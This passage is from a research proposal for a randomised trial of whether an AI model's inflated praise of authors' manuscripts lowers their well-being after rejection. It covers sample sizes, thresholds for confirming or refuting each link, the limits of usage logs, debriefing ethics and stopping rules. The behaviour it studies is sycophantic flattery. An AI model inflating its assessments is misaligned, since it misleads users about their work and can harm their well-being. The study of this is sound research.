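people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Halving the effect size (d) quadruples the sample needed to detect it. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 people in each group, and an effect of 0.05 requires 6,280.

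Effects of this size are realistic. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report that giving up Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and that doing the same with Instagram improved it by 0.041. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a well-being app for students, the effects on loneliness and belonging were about 0.03 and 0.04. One flattering assessment seems unlikely to change general well-being much more than six weeks without Facebook.

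The formula counts only authors who are rejected and still answering surveys at the end. The next table shows how many authors to enrol in each group if the analysis is limited to these authors.

| Setting | To detect 0.1 | To detect 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone rejected and followed up | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Journal rejecting 90%, with 70% followed up | 2,490 | 9,970 |
| NeurIPS 2021 acceptance rate, with 70% followed up | 3,020 | 12,090 |
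| Journal rejecting 90%, with 37% followed up | 4,700 | 18,810 |

The last row uses the follow-up rate in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Reaching participants again after three months should be easier, especially if they are paid for each survey.

A trial at a single conference could barely detect an effect of 0.1, which would require 6,040 papers across two groups. NeurIPS received 9,034 papers in 2021, and at least one author answered the survey for 6,278 of them. But joining a trial is much more work than answering a single question, so participation would probably be lower. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would require 24,180 papers, so the trial would have to cover several conferences or recruit through the AI system itself.

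Adjusting for each person's earlier score would reduce these sample sizes. If scores before and after correlate at 0.6, the sample can be 36% smaller (0.6² = 0.36). *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* used regressions that adjust for earlier scores.

If harm is proportional to the rise in authors' estimates of their chance of acceptance, and praise raises those estimates by 10 points instead of 20, then the effect on well-being halves and the trial needs four times as many people. A pilot with a few hundred authors should therefore measure the change in expectations first. That change might be small, because the median estimate at NeurIPS was already 70%.

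An average can also hide large losses among some people. If the standard deviation of the WHO-5 is 20 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2 points, far below the meaningful change of 10. But an average loss of 2 points could mean that everyone loses 2 points, or that one person in five loses 10 and the rest lose nothing. The trial should report both the average and the share of each group whose score fell by at least 10 points.

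### Which results would settle each link

To refute a link, the trial needs a negligible range set in advance, like the one in the social anxiety trial, and a confidence interval entirely within that range. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* describes how to plan for this. If the range is ±0.1 standard deviations and the true effect is zero, a standard equivalence test with 80% power needs about 1,710 people per group, slightly more than the ordinary test needs.

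The thresholds below are proposals. A different research team could defend others, provided that it published them before seeing the data.

| Link | Confirmed if | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant inflates its assessment | The chances implied by its ordinary feedback clearly exceed actual acceptance rates | They match those rates |
| 2. The expectation rises | Praised authors' estimates rise at least 5 points above those of authors with no feedback, and the gap lasts until the day before the news | The interval for the gap lies within ±5 points |
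| 3. An adverse outcome follows | Many authors whose hopes rose are rejected | Nearly all of them succeed |
| 4. The gap causes disappointment | Rejected authors are more disappointed that day after inflated than after calibrated feedback, by at least 0.1 standard deviations | The interval lies within ±0.1 |
| 5. Well-being falls for long enough to matter | The WHO-5 is at least 0.1 standard deviations lower at one month | The interval lies within ±0.1 |

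The assistant rarely states a number, so to measure the first link, readers who know nothing about the decisions would have to translate its words into probabilities.

Some combinations of results would be more informative than any single row. If the first four links held but the fifth failed, praise would make the day of a rejection worse but do no detectable harm afterwards. If well-being fell at one month even though expectations hadn't risen, the five-link explanation would be wrong, and the harm might instead come from tying self-worth to success.

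Confirming the fourth link also requires evidence that disappointment depends on expectation. One way to get it is to randomly assign people to different amounts of inflation, so that the groups leave with average estimates of, say, 20%, 35% and 70%. Disappointment should then be greater in the groups with higher estimates. This design could also test the suggestion from the football data that bad news harms people mainly when they were confident of success.

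### What usage logs can and can't show

AI companies already hold logs of millions of conversations in which users ask about their own work. Analyzing these logs would be inexpensive, would cover ordinary use, and could establish how often the assistant overpraises. It would also include writers who ask about the same manuscript every night, whom a trial with one round of feedback would miss.

Logs are much weaker evidence of whether praise causes harm. Better manuscripts presumably get more praise, and confident people may ask for feedback in ways that attract it. Logs also miss most outcomes, because a rejection appears only if the author comes back to discuss it, which leaves out anyone who gives up on both the book and the assistant.

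Surveying users can provide the missing outcomes, but it doesn't show what caused them. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) note that earlier evaluations rarely checked for harms such as inflated self-perception. They tracked changes in users of the mental-health chatbot Ash over four weeks and related these changes to how much people used it. But people who start using such a chatbot when they feel bad may improve anyway, and feeling better may change how much they use it.

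*Living with AI Companions* used a Heckman correction to account for users who didn't return. The method estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results accordingly. It works only if the model of who returns is right. If users leave because they are disappointed, and nothing else in the data predicts their leaving, the results will still be biased.

Companies can get closer to an experiment when they change a model. If an update makes an assistant more flattering, writers who asked about their manuscripts the week before should be similar in other respects to those who asked the week after. Researchers could later survey both groups about their decisions and feelings. A gradual release to randomly chosen users would be better still, because adding the surveys would make it a randomised trial.

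### The ethics of inflating praise

Deliberately misleading someone about two years of work could cause the harm that the trial is meant to measure. Researchers who deceive participants usually rely on a debriefing, in which they reveal the truth afterwards. Miketta and Friese (2019), in *Debriefed but still troubled?*, tested how well this works in six studies by giving people false feedback on their intelligence, attractiveness or likability. Debriefing, especially a long personal one, reduced the harm from negative feedback but didn't remove it, and some effects on people's feelings lasted two weeks or longer.

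The false feedback in this trial would be positive, so the results may not carry over exactly. But in both cases, people can keep believing feedback after its source has been discredited. Miketta (2018) reports in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* that most debriefings simply retract the false information. In a study of false memories, *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2022) got better results with a debriefing that named the misinformation and explained how such errors arise. The equivalent in the praise trial would be to show authors the inflated passages alongside the calibrated assessment.

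Debriefing authors before the decision would remove the expectation under study, but waiting until the three-month survey would leave them with a false belief while they decide where to submit next. Debriefing everyone straight after the one-month survey would protect the main outcome and limit the deception, but the three-month results would then come from people who know the truth.

A better design would avoid new deception by comparing the assistant's ordinary feedback, including any inflation it already contains, with a calibrated version. Nobody would then receive more inflated feedback than they would outside the trial. The difference between the groups would be smaller than with deliberately extreme praise, so the sample would have to be larger, but the result would describe the system people actually use. If the ordinary feedback turned out not to be inflated, there would be no harm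 of this kind to measure.

This design still requires consent. Authors should know that they may receive one of several versions of the feedback, that some versions may be less accurate, and that the researchers will survey them about their mood and record the decision. Telling them on the consent form that "we may praise your work too much" would make them discount the praise, so an ethics board would have to approve a less specific description. People who are already severely depressed should not take part. People who are about to stake their savings or job on the result should not take part in the version with early feedback.

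### Stopping rules and privacy

A safety board independent of the researchers and the AI company should see the results by group while the trial is running. It needs written rules for stopping, such as a specified excess of severe reactions in one group. The threshold has to be stricter than the usual 5% significance level because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. With five equally spaced checks, a trial with no real effect has about a 14% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level at least once. The board could also stop the trial if the first thousand participants showed no difference in expectations between groups, since there would be little reason to keep giving people inflated feedback.

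Researchers should act on individual safety concerns before the group results are in. The last item on the PHQ-9 covers thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, and a clinician should call the same day if a participant's answer is worrying. That help might reduce the harm that the trial measures, but this is acceptable.

The data would link unpublished manuscripts, depression scores and private conversations. The AI company needs the conversations to run the assistant, but it doesn't need to know who became depressed. A university team could hold the survey answers under separate codes, and should promise participants that nobody will train a model on their manuscripts. Editors must not see participants' predictions. NeurIPS told authors that nobody would see their answers during review and that the answers wouldn't affect decisions. Without that promise, an author might claim a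 90% chance of acceptance in order to impress the committee.
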